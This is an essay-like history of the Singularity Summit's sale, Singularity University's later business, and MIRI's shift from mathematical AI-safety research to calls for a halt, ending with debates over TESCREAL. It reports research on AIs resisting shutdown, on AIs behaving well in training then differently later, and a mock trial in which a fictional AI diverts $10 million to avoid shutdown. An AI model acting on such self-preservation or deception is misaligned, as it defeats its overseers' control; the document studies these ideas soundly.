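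Readers corrected Fox on several points. Besides explaining how little Kurzweil had done as a board member, Muehlhauser told Fox that he was wrong about a new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Fox had dated it to early 2013 and thought it was well established. Its founders had created it in mid-2012 and attracted a lot of press, but they had no funding yet and were waiting to hear about a grant application. Someone else objected to Fox calling the previous owner of singularity.org a domain squatter, since the owner had run a modest but useful site there and had behaved honestly when he sold it. Fox apologised and changed the text.

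Fox regarded the Institute's years of work on rationality as a good way to find recruits but a distraction from AI risk. In the most important correction, Muehlhauser replied that recruitment had been the purpose of that work. Fox, who had found the Institute through its website in 2005, admitted that he had wrongly expected other recruits to arrive the same way.

Nobody in the discussion disputed his claim that there had been no feud, but no one from the University took part, and Muehlhauser himself wondered what its spokesperson would say. One past donor was "delighted" that the Summit had gone and expected to give more to MIRI than if it had kept the conference.

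### A trademark settlement or a parting over beliefs?

The sale can look like the settlement of a trademark problem between two friendly organisations. The Institute sold the University the brand and the domain, and the University bought Singularity Hub in the same few weeks. A settlement would also explain why the Institute changed its name so quickly. In 2012 Muehlhauser had written that the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year, and it is hard to see why he would have changed his mind so soon without the deal.

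But neither side mentioned a registered trademark, a complaint or a threat of legal action. By MIRI's account, the University had come to buy the conference. If confusion had been the only problem, the University could have bought the name and left the Institute to run the Summit under another title. A trademark settlement would not explain why the Institute was willing to give up its best-known event and main source of earned income.

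A difference in beliefs explains that better. The Institute wanted to devote its time and money to Friendly AI, and it spent most of the proceeds on it. The University wanted a conference on eight subjects that it taught.

The timing of the sale does not fit this explanation well. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the singularity since before the first Summit but still appeared on the same programmes, and Kurzweil spoke at the last one, less than two months before the sale. Muehlhauser's statement that the Institute would otherwise have kept the Summit is even harder to reconcile with a split over doctrine. Muehlhauser represented one of the parties, but he was writing for supporters who mostly welcomed the move to research, and he would have pleased them more by saying that the Institute had been determined to give up the Summit.

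The situation changed in 2011 and 2012, when the University made an offer for the Summit and the Institute had a new director who wanted more research. Their beliefs affected what the Summit was worth to each of them. The University sold courses on medicine, robotics and energy, so a famous conference on all of those subjects was good advertising. The Institute thought the future depended on a few mathematical problems, and the Summit took up staff time that could go into solving them. Because the Summit was worth more to the University, the two could agree on a price without having fallen out.

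The two sides remained on good terms afterwards. Late in 2013, MIRI staff reviewed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book, which describes MIRI's mission and work in some detail. Muehlhauser's review appeared on Kurzweil's website, where about 8,500 people read it within a month. Louie Helm published his on Singularity Hub, which the University owned by then, and by MIRI's count it led to at least 60 sales of the book.

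## What became of the Summit, the University and the Institute, 2013 to 2026

### The Summit after 2012

Under the terms of the sale, the Institute, now called MIRI, was to help produce some of the later Summits. In April 2013 MIRI told its supporters that it still co-produced the conference with the University, but there was no Summit that year. In January 2014 MIRI still expected to co-produce the Summit "for the next couple years", but the University had not yet set a date for the next one.

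It seems never to have set one. In 2026 MIRI still had a web page describing the Summit as an annual conference of about 25 speakers that it produced with the University. The two almost certainly never produced a Summit together, and the page's list of talks ends with 2012.

The University held its own conference on 15 and 16 November 2013 at the Liszt Academy of Music in Budapest. Brad Templeton, who taught at the University and had spoken at the 2009 Summit, advertised it in his blog post *Robocars European Tour* (2013) as a combination of the Summit series and the University's programme, and wrote that most of the faculty would attend. The old Summit had depended on outside speakers such as Chalmers and Hassabis, so the Budapest conference was probably closer to a short version of the University's course.

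The Liszt Academy (2013) called the Budapest meeting the University's first Summit and its first event outside the United States. It also named NASA as one of the University's founders, a mistake NASA had tried to correct in 2009. Two months after the meeting, MIRI wrote that the University had not yet scheduled the next Singularity Summit, so it evidently did not count Budapest as one.

In 2016 the University started the Global Summit, a yearly conference in San Francisco. Singularity University (2017) expected 1,500 participants at the second meeting, nearly twice the usual audience of the old Singularity Summit, and advertised work in AI, virtual reality, blockchain, robotics, digital biology, healthcare and nanotechnology. Silicon UK's *Singularity University to Hold 2019 Global Summit in San Francisco* (2019) lists a session on AI's "Hope, Hype, and Reality" at the fourth meeting, alongside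 sessions on learning and investment. The University numbered these meetings from 2016, so it regarded them as a new series rather than a continuation of the conference it had bought.

Singularity University also held summits abroad. The first in South Africa began eight days after the 2017 Global Summit ended, and dealt with the effects of new technologies on healthcare, security, design and finance, according to Engineering News' *Singularity University to host inaugural African summit*. Others followed in Sydney and Athens. In 2024 and 2025 there were events in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India. Some were called Singularity Summit, although the Institute's conference of that name had ended in October 2012.

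### The University becomes a company

In the summer of 2012, a few months before it bought the Summit, the University began converting from a nonprofit into a benefit corporation, a company that may pay profits to shareholders but whose directors must also consider a public purpose. The new company incorporated in 2013 as Singularity Education Group and kept "Singularity University" as its trading name.

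The change hurt the summer course most. Google's grant of $1.5 million a year was enough to pay the full $25,000 tuition for 60 students in a class of 80, and for a time the course was free. Google's support for a key programme ended in 2017, according to Bloomberg's 2019 news report *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. By 2019 the University had replaced the summer course with a $30,000 Global Startup Program, which consisted of two three-week visits and a year of online networking.

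In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of the University. It covered the loss of Google's funding and allegations that included theft by an executive, discrimination, and the sexual assault of a student by a teacher in 2013. Two days later the chief executive, Rob Nail, objected in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018) that many of the accusations concerned "a predecessor organization" and people who had since left. He wrote that the company did not tolerate discrimination, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices lawful.

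The predecessor was the nonprofit version of the University. Nail was right that it was a separate legal body, but this was a weak defence because the company had kept the nonprofit's name, founders and courses, and Nail himself had run both. His reply also did not address the individual allegations.

Nail disputed the account of Google's grant in more detail. He wrote that the University had decided to suspend and redesign the summer course months before Google acted, and that Google had then reduced its funding for the course but kept supporting another programme for start-ups. He said that the University had dismissed 14 employees because the suspension left them without work, and that Google was open to paying again once the course returned. Events may well have happened in the order he described, but Google does not appear to have resumed the grant. In 2019 Bloomberg still reported that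 the support had ended, and students were paying $30,000. Google had also told Bloomberg that one of its managers, whom the University's website still listed as an adviser, had left the advisory board.

The company still raised $32 million in the same month as the investigation, with Boeing among the leading investors. But in 2019 its executive chairman, Erik Anderson, told the faculty by email that Nail was leaving and jobs would be cut. A person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that about 60 people would lose their jobs, many of whom heard the news while working at the summit in Athens. The company also moved its headquarters that year from the NASA site, its home since 2009, to Santa Clara.

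Singularity University appointed Steve Leonard, who had run a technology investment company owned by the government of Singapore, as chief executive from May 2020. It then had 190 local chapters and partners in eight countries, and described itself as a community of more than 350,000 people. When the company renamed itself Singularity Group in 2021, Singularity University said it had helped more than 70,000 leaders. The counts of community members and leaders measure different things, and neither shows how many people had paid for a course.

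Leonard took over at the start of the pandemic, a bad time to sell in-person courses. Early in 2021 Diamandis led a mostly maskless meeting in Santa Monica for Abundance360, a membership programme he had founded that belonged to the group. According to MIT Technology Review, the meeting broke a local stay-at-home order and the virus spread among those attending.

Anderson became chief executive himself on 1 January 2023, according to Singularity University. He had founded the investment firm WestRiver Group. *Aaron Vaccaro*, a Singularity University staff profile, describes the firm as the University's lead investor since 2016. Vaccaro, who became president in 2023, had been a vice-president of WestRiver and remains a partner there. So by 2023 people from the lead investor held both top management posts in an organisation that had started as a nonprofit.

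### What the University sells in 2026

The main product is still a short course for managers. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days in Mountain View for $15,900, excluding travel and hotel. That is $3,180 a day, compared with nearly $1,700 in 2012. American consumer prices rose by roughly 40 per cent over the same period, so the real increase is about a third. A full course of 120 people, all paying full price, would bring in $1.9 million, more than all the executive courses of 2011 combined.

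The University also reaches managers through a series of courses it developed with the French business school INSEAD, and through online courses, which it has started selling to people who can't attend in person. It repeated its founding belief when it announced the online courses, saying that technology, collaboration and "bold thinking" can solve the world's most complex problems.

AI has become a much larger part of Singularity University's business. The University promises that its AI Bootcamp 2026 will turn "uncertainty into strategy" with practical advice on adopting AI, governing it and using AI agents. Governance here presumably means a company's rules for its own use of AI. That is still more than Simon Levene found at the Los Angeles course in 2012, when he complained that the lecturers glossed over ethics and regulation. But a manager can learn to govern a company's AI agents without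 considering whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the University doesn't include that question in its sales pitch.

### MIRI's years of mathematics

MIRI had gone from three programmes to one. In its plan for 2013, it divided the open questions about Friendly AI into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems were those that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to work out what humanity would want if it knew more. MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematics over time, as Claude Shannon had done in the 1940s with the vague idea of information. It began with the mathematics problems, which outsiders could take up more easily.

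One such problem was the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether a program can rely on its successor's reasoning. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule, it must establish that whatever the replacement proves is true, so it has to prove the sentence "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" for every statement P.

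In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove such a sentence only if it can already prove P itself. If the program could prove the sentence for every P, it could prove everything, including that 0 equals 1 and that every action is safe. The program can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor still weaker axioms, so a machine meant to improve itself thousands of times could rely on less and less of its own reasoning.

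MIRI also studied how people could switch such a machine off. Omohundro had argued at the 2007 Summit that an AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, considered an AI with a shutdown button but did not solve the problem. Designers could reward the AI for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but it will try to keep people away from the button if the reward is worth less than carrying on, and to get the button pressed if the reward is worth more. They could adjust the reward so that the AI is exactly indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors.

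Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, proposed a more modest kind of machine in *Quantilizers* (2016). An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score, which may be something extreme that no person would do. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a person might plausibly take and chooses at random from, say, the 1 per cent with the highest scores. Suppose that one in a million of the person's possible actions would be disastrous. Even if all of these are in the top 1 per cent, the chance that the machine picks one is at most 1 in 10,000. But the risk accumulates with repeated use, and after 10,000 independent choices at that level of risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

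In 2012 Karnofsky had doubted that theory of this kind would be relevant when general AI arrived. He was largely right. Companies built their most capable systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and these networks do not prove theorems about their actions or maximise a score that somebody wrote down. MIRI's papers identified problems that remained important, and researchers still use the word "corrigibility" for an AI's willingness to accept correction. But the papers did not give engineers a way to find out what goals a trained network had, or to change them reliably.

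Karnofsky also changed his mind about funding MIRI. He had written in 2012 that withholding money would probably do more good than donating. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020, each spread over two years. The second grant came to $3.85 million a year, four times the Institute's income in 2011. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave several million dollars more in 2021.

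### The audience MIRI wanted

MIRI cut back its public work as planned, and without a Summit it reached very few people directly in 2013. By Muehlhauser's estimates, published by MIRI, its general talks about superintelligence drew about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 and 15 at two smaller technology companies, and 50 at a conference on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The total was under 200, compared with 800 at a typical Summit. Only the conference talk had led to donations that he knew of.

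Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction did much better. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry is an orphan adopted by an Oxford professor, and he investigates magic by experiment. Muehlhauser usually asked first-time donors and first-time contributors of useful research how they had found MIRI, and by 2013 this story was the most common answer. MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. Muehlhauser guessed from web traffic that 100 to 400 paperback readers a month went on to read the rest of the story online.

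His explanation also helps to show why MIRI did not miss the Summit. Most of the people Yudkowsky had reached through their interest in future technology reacted to his arguments with loose associations. The story and the LessWrong essays attracted people who wanted to reason better, and they were more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI risk. Muehlhauser's evidence is thin, because he could only ask people who had already come forward. Yudkowsky's salary while writing was also a cost. But Muehlhauser may well have been right that an audience that had come to hear about longevity and robots was a poor place to look for mathematicians.

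In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser promised to reduce public outreach further and leave most of it to institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, the new Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the writer James Barrat. That year Bostrom, who had spoken at the first Summit, published *Superintelligence*, and public and scientific interest in the dangers of AI rose sharply with little help from MIRI.

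### From mathematics to a call for a halt

MIRI started a new set of research projects in 2017 and kept most of the results private, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. By late 2020 its leaders considered the effort largely a failure. Meanwhile, AI companies were making rapid progress with methods that MIRI thought nobody knew how to make safe. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that AI development would end in human extinction if companies carried on as they were, though it did not consider this inevitable.

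In January 2024, chief executive Malo Bourgon announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would continue some technical research but would now concentrate on policy and on communicating with the public. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until researchers understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse. One reader who welcomed the plan reasoned that if people cannot speed up work on safety, they have to slow down work on capabilities. The same reader wondered whether employees hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving the problem could become good at politics.

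This belatedly answered Kip Werking, who had asked in 2006 why the Institute did not try to delay the singularity. Once MIRI stopped expecting to work out in time how to build a safe superintelligence, delay was the main option left. An agreement between governments also avoids Werking's objection that one person's effort hardly matters, because it binds everyone who might build a superintelligence. However, it requires rival states to trust or inspect one another.

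Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, presented the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. The engineers do not design the goals that result, and nobody can read them. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded humans for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain no energy. A trained AI might likewise behave well in training and want something very different when it has more options. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would kill people, even without hating them, by using the land, energy and materials they need to live. Its makers would not survive a failed attempt, so they could not learn from it.

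Most of the argument was familiar to anyone who had attended the early Summits. Omohundro had described the competition for resources in 2007, and Yudkowsky had said even earlier that the builders had to get it right the first time. The account of training was newer and made the argument more relevant to the systems companies were building.

The authors have good grounds for writing that nobody can reliably choose or check a trained system's goals, but the near-certainty in the title is much harder to justify. Developers can test weaker systems, find some of their faults and use what they learn on the next ones, and the authors have to show that none of this will carry over to a system much more capable than its testers. They give good reasons to fear that it won't, since a system clever enough to recognise a test can behave differently afterwards. But these reasons make a stronger case for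 a serious danger than for a particular outcome.

In 2026 MIRI still prioritises public communication and technical AI governance, which includes working out how countries could verify a halt. The most powerful systems need many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors could look for the chips. Inspection gets harder as programmers learn to get the same results with fewer chips.

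MIRI has thus returned to the public outreach it gave up after the last Summit. It once used outreach to find money and gifted researchers to help it build a safe superintelligence, and it shared the stage with people who looked forward to one. It now wants voters and governments to stop everyone from building one. The reasons it gave for leaving outreach to others have also weakened. It had relied on the greater prestige of universities, but Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and few of the others doing outreach were asking for anything as drastic as a halt.

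### Kurzweil at Google

In December 2012, the month the University bought the Summit, Larry Page hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering at Google to work on machine learning and language understanding. Page had attended the University's founding conference. Kurzweil had predicted for decades that computers would understand language, and he could now use Google's data and computers to work toward that. His team's best-known product was Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails.

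*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's sequel to his 2005 book, came out in June 2024. He kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In 2005 many experts had thought 2029 far too early, but by 2024 the heads of several AI companies expected human-level AI at about that time or sooner, which made Kurzweil one of the more cautious forecasters.

His medical dates have not held up as well. At the first Summit, he forecast that by 2021 medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he said he expected people to start regaining a full year of life for each year they lived by about 2032. His forecast had slipped by about eleven years in less than twenty. This fits Norvig and Horgan's objection at the Summits that exponential progress in computing does not spread to other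 fields on the same schedule.

Kurzweil also had more to offer on how to deal with the dangers of AI than in 2005, when he admitted that his plan sounded vague. In the new book's chapter "Peril", he describes methods that researchers had since proposed, such as having two AI systems argue while a person judges which is telling the truth. He was cautiously optimistic that such work would succeed. He still expected people to start merging with AI in the 2030s.

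In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky signed it. Kurzweil called "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague a criterion to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. In 2005 he had objected to giving up dangerous technologies for similar reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the proposed pause was too limited and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

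## Whether optimists and worriers formed one movement

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky rejected the pause letter for opposite reasons, although they had spoken at the same conferences for years. Outsiders have explained this alliance as a religion, as one ideology with a hopeful and a fearful side, and as a way to recruit people and money for research on AI safety. These explanations need different evidence, because people who speak at the same conferences may not hold the same beliefs, and those who do may still want different things.

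### The religious reading

John Horgan criticised the University's press coverage in a 2010 piece for Scientific American. He called the singularity's believers a cult and repeated the joke that they were waiting for the "rapture of the geeks". He described the 2008 Summit, where he had been a speaker, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or only used them to sell books, courses and health supplements. Horgan wrote about Kurzweil and the University but did not mention the Institute.

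The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci made a more careful case in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, and found the same pattern. The believer feels trapped in a flawed world, expects a perfect one to replace it soon, and expects to live there forever in a new body. God guarantees this in the ancient texts, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution to move human minds into machines from bodies that learn slowly and die. In their books, the dead also return as simulations.

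Geraci developed the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI*, also from 2010. Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarise another parallel from the book in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. In Christian tradition, Jesus rules the earth for a thousand years before its final destruction. Similarly, Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to create a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

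Geraci counts transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind) as a religion, using a definition from the historian David Chidester. Chidester defines religion as the work of deciding what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This includes transhumanists, though they mostly call themselves philosophical or scientific. It would also include much science fiction and the debate over animal rights, so meeting the definition doesn't establish very much.

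Geraci's most dramatic evidence for the influence of these beliefs was the University, which had a NASA address and money from Google. Because it used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, he inferred that its teachers and participants assumed business success would depend on preparing for "the AI apocalypse". This inference is weak, because the courses looked about ten years ahead and some students had come to meet investors. Geraci himself cites a Popular Science article that rejected the word "cultish" and called the participants "stunningly sane brainiacs".

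Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of criticism in 2007, three years before Horgan's article, in his essay on the three schools, published by MIRI. He complained of a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he called apocalyptism. He described someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article, takes in none of the three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" and that it must be "geek religion". He objected that the label replaces the schools' claims, which a critic can dispute, with a claim about the people who hold them.

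Horgan later interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American and asked him why Horgan was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Some people will be escapists whether or not a machine can keep improving itself, so finding escapists reveals little about whether one can. The way to find out is to examine the evidence directly, and Yudkowsky thought some already existed. If intelligence had a ceiling near the human level, chess programs should have gained less and less from better hardware and software once they passed the best humans, but their gains had not shrunk.

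This is a good answer to the charge of "cult", though Horgan had also argued from the slow progress of genetics and neuroscience. It hardly affects Geraci, who sets aside whether the predictions are accurate and asks why they appeal to the public. Motives also matter in one respect, since people who badly want a forecast to be true are poor judges of it. In 2010, Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 per cent. Some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

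An exchange at the last Summit, in 2012, fits the religious reading very well. A man in the audience told Kurzweil that he too was in his sixties. "Do you think we'll make it?" he asked, his voice faltering. The reporter for Mic took a few seconds to realise that the man meant immortality. Kurzweil replied that in 25 years medicine would be adding a year of life for every year that passed, and that they had "a very good chance of making it through." He was as confident as he had been at the first Summit, though his date had since moved from 2021 to 2037.

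Muehlhauser's talk at the same Summit does not fit the comparison with religion. He admitted that general AI was unlikely to serve humanity's goals and said that the key to saving the world was new mathematics. In the apocalypses Geraci studied, God has already settled who wins, whereas the Institute expected people to lose unless somebody solved a hard problem in time. Steven Pinker's place on the programme does not fit the comparison well either, since he had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity."

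The anthropologist Abou Farman has studied people who hope to defeat death by technology. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he examines immortality as a secular and scientific idea rather than as Christianity in disguise. In *Transhumanism* (2022), he objects that Geraci's approach does not account for the technologies, philosophies and ideas of personhood that transhumanists have produced. He prefers to ask what kinds of people these ideas and practices create, a question that can be answered without deciding whether transhumanism is a religion.

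### One ideology with a hopeful and a fearful side

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven outlooks that they believe supply much of the motive for building AGI. Globaia's digest of the paper lists prominent people under each outlook. The last column of the table lists only those who took part in a Summit.

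| Outlook | Central belief | Summit participants linked to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something better than human | Bostrom, More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform history | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Goertzel |
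| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Thiel |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Bostrom |
| Longtermism | The far future matters most, because most people may live then | Bostrom |

The digest lists the Institute, the University and the Summit together under singularitarianism. Every row has at least one Summit participant, which supports the claim that the outlooks overlapped. But Bostrom is in four rows and Yudkowsky in three, so the overlap may partly reflect a few people joining many causes.

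Torres had already explained the reasoning in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. On this account, adherents of all seven outlooks look forward to a future in which technology brings abundance, ends death and fills space with posthuman minds. Superintelligent AI is the fastest way to get there, but if it turns on its makers, everyone dies and that future is lost. The same hope therefore makes people both hurry to build AI and fear it. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen want the same future but disagree about the odds of catastrophe.

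Longtermism makes the fear much stronger. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average, compared with about 8 × 10⁹ people alive today. Torres worries that somebody who accepts such calculations could justify almost any harm to the living. When Yudkowsky was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

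Torres points to overlapping membership and also argues that each outlook grew out of earlier ones. Transhumanism took its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. Gebru and Torres conclude that attitudes from eugenics survive among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. The two want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because a system meant to do everything can't be tested for safety in the same way.

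This ancestry is a good reason to look for Huxley's prejudices in later writers, and Bostrom's list suggests that the search is worthwhile. But the ancestry does not help us decide whether an AI would resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan applies here too.

Bostrom's talk at the first Summit, in 2006, is strong evidence that optimists and worriers shared an ideology. His list of existential disasters included the "crunch", in which humanity survives but stops developing. Farman points out that Bostrom's written version counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe even if human life continues. Someone who had no wish to become posthuman would not call that a disaster, so for Bostrom, at least, what he feared depended partly on what he hoped for.

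The two sides also met outside the Summit. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* (Farman 2019) describes a mock trial in December 2007 at the Florida headquarters of Terasem, a transhumanist group that promotes "joyful immortality". In the invented case, an AI called Bina48 learned that its owner meant to shut it down and moved $10 million of his winnings from an online game into its own account. Michael Anissimov of the Institute testified, as did Max More and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A real judge ruled that Bina48 was a person, and the audience cheered. Three months earlier, Omohundro had warned the second Summit about machines that acquire resources and resist being switched off. Evidently, people in the same small circle could see nearly the same story as either a civil rights victory or a warning.

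Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very odd, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and equal laws, and could usefully call this "liberal democracy", but would be wrong to conclude that the parties wanted the same laws. Brennan thinks Torres makes a similar mistake by treating anyone who holds one belief in the bundle as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

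Brennan also denies that the worriers depend on enormous future populations. Most of them expect dangerous AI well before 2100, and someone who thinks it could kill everybody in thirty years has enough reason to worry for the sake of people already alive. Omohundro's 2007 argument supports this, since it starts from what a machine needs to pursue a goal and requires no opinion on immortality. So does Torres's position. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants even though the two disagree about posthumans and the far future.

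A later summary of the theory, Torres's reference-work entry *TESCREAL*, goes further by attributing to the movement the view that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. In 2011, however, the Institute's staff rejected Karnofsky's suggestion that they sell AI software, because they feared helping somebody else build a dangerous AI. An organisation that wanted AGI as quickly as possible would be unlikely to have given that reason.

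### The Summit as field-building

A third explanation does not require a common creed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four practices that keep the community going: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research, and prize competitions. As an example, it describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while spending evenings reading about how to make such models safer.

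The same reasoning can explain the Summit, although none of the four practices is a public conference. A field with no university departments of its own needs some other way to find people and look respectable. A popular event attracts hundreds of visitors, and a few of them stay to give money or do research. On this view, the Institute put Kurzweil on the programme because people would come to hear him, and it hardly mattered whether he agreed with Yudkowsky. Emerson had given much the same reasons in 2006 for publicising the Institute.

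Tomer Kagan, a donor and board member, fits this explanation, since Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing him in. Jaan Tallinn is weak evidence that the Summits recruited people, because he was already giving money to the Institute months before he first spoke at one. He would otherwise be a more impressive example than Kagan, since he later helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

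By 2013, new supporters most often told Muehlhauser that they had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, not through the Summit. This fits badly with the view that optimists and worriers formed one movement, as does Karnofsky's complaint that few of the Summit's impressive speakers endorsed the Institute's mission. A defender of that view could answer that the conference made the Institute look serious to people who then arrived by other routes. That is plausible, but nobody asked the new supporters about it.

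The Summit did build a field, though not only the one the Institute intended. Its most valuable introduction was between Thiel and DeepMind's founders, who were raising money to create AGI. The student whom Ahmed and colleagues imagine also ends up at a company that builds AI. Torres cites Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind as evidence that longtermists helped to start the race for AGI. The meeting with Thiel is easier to explain, because Hassabis did not believe in the singularity and had come to the Summit to find an investor.
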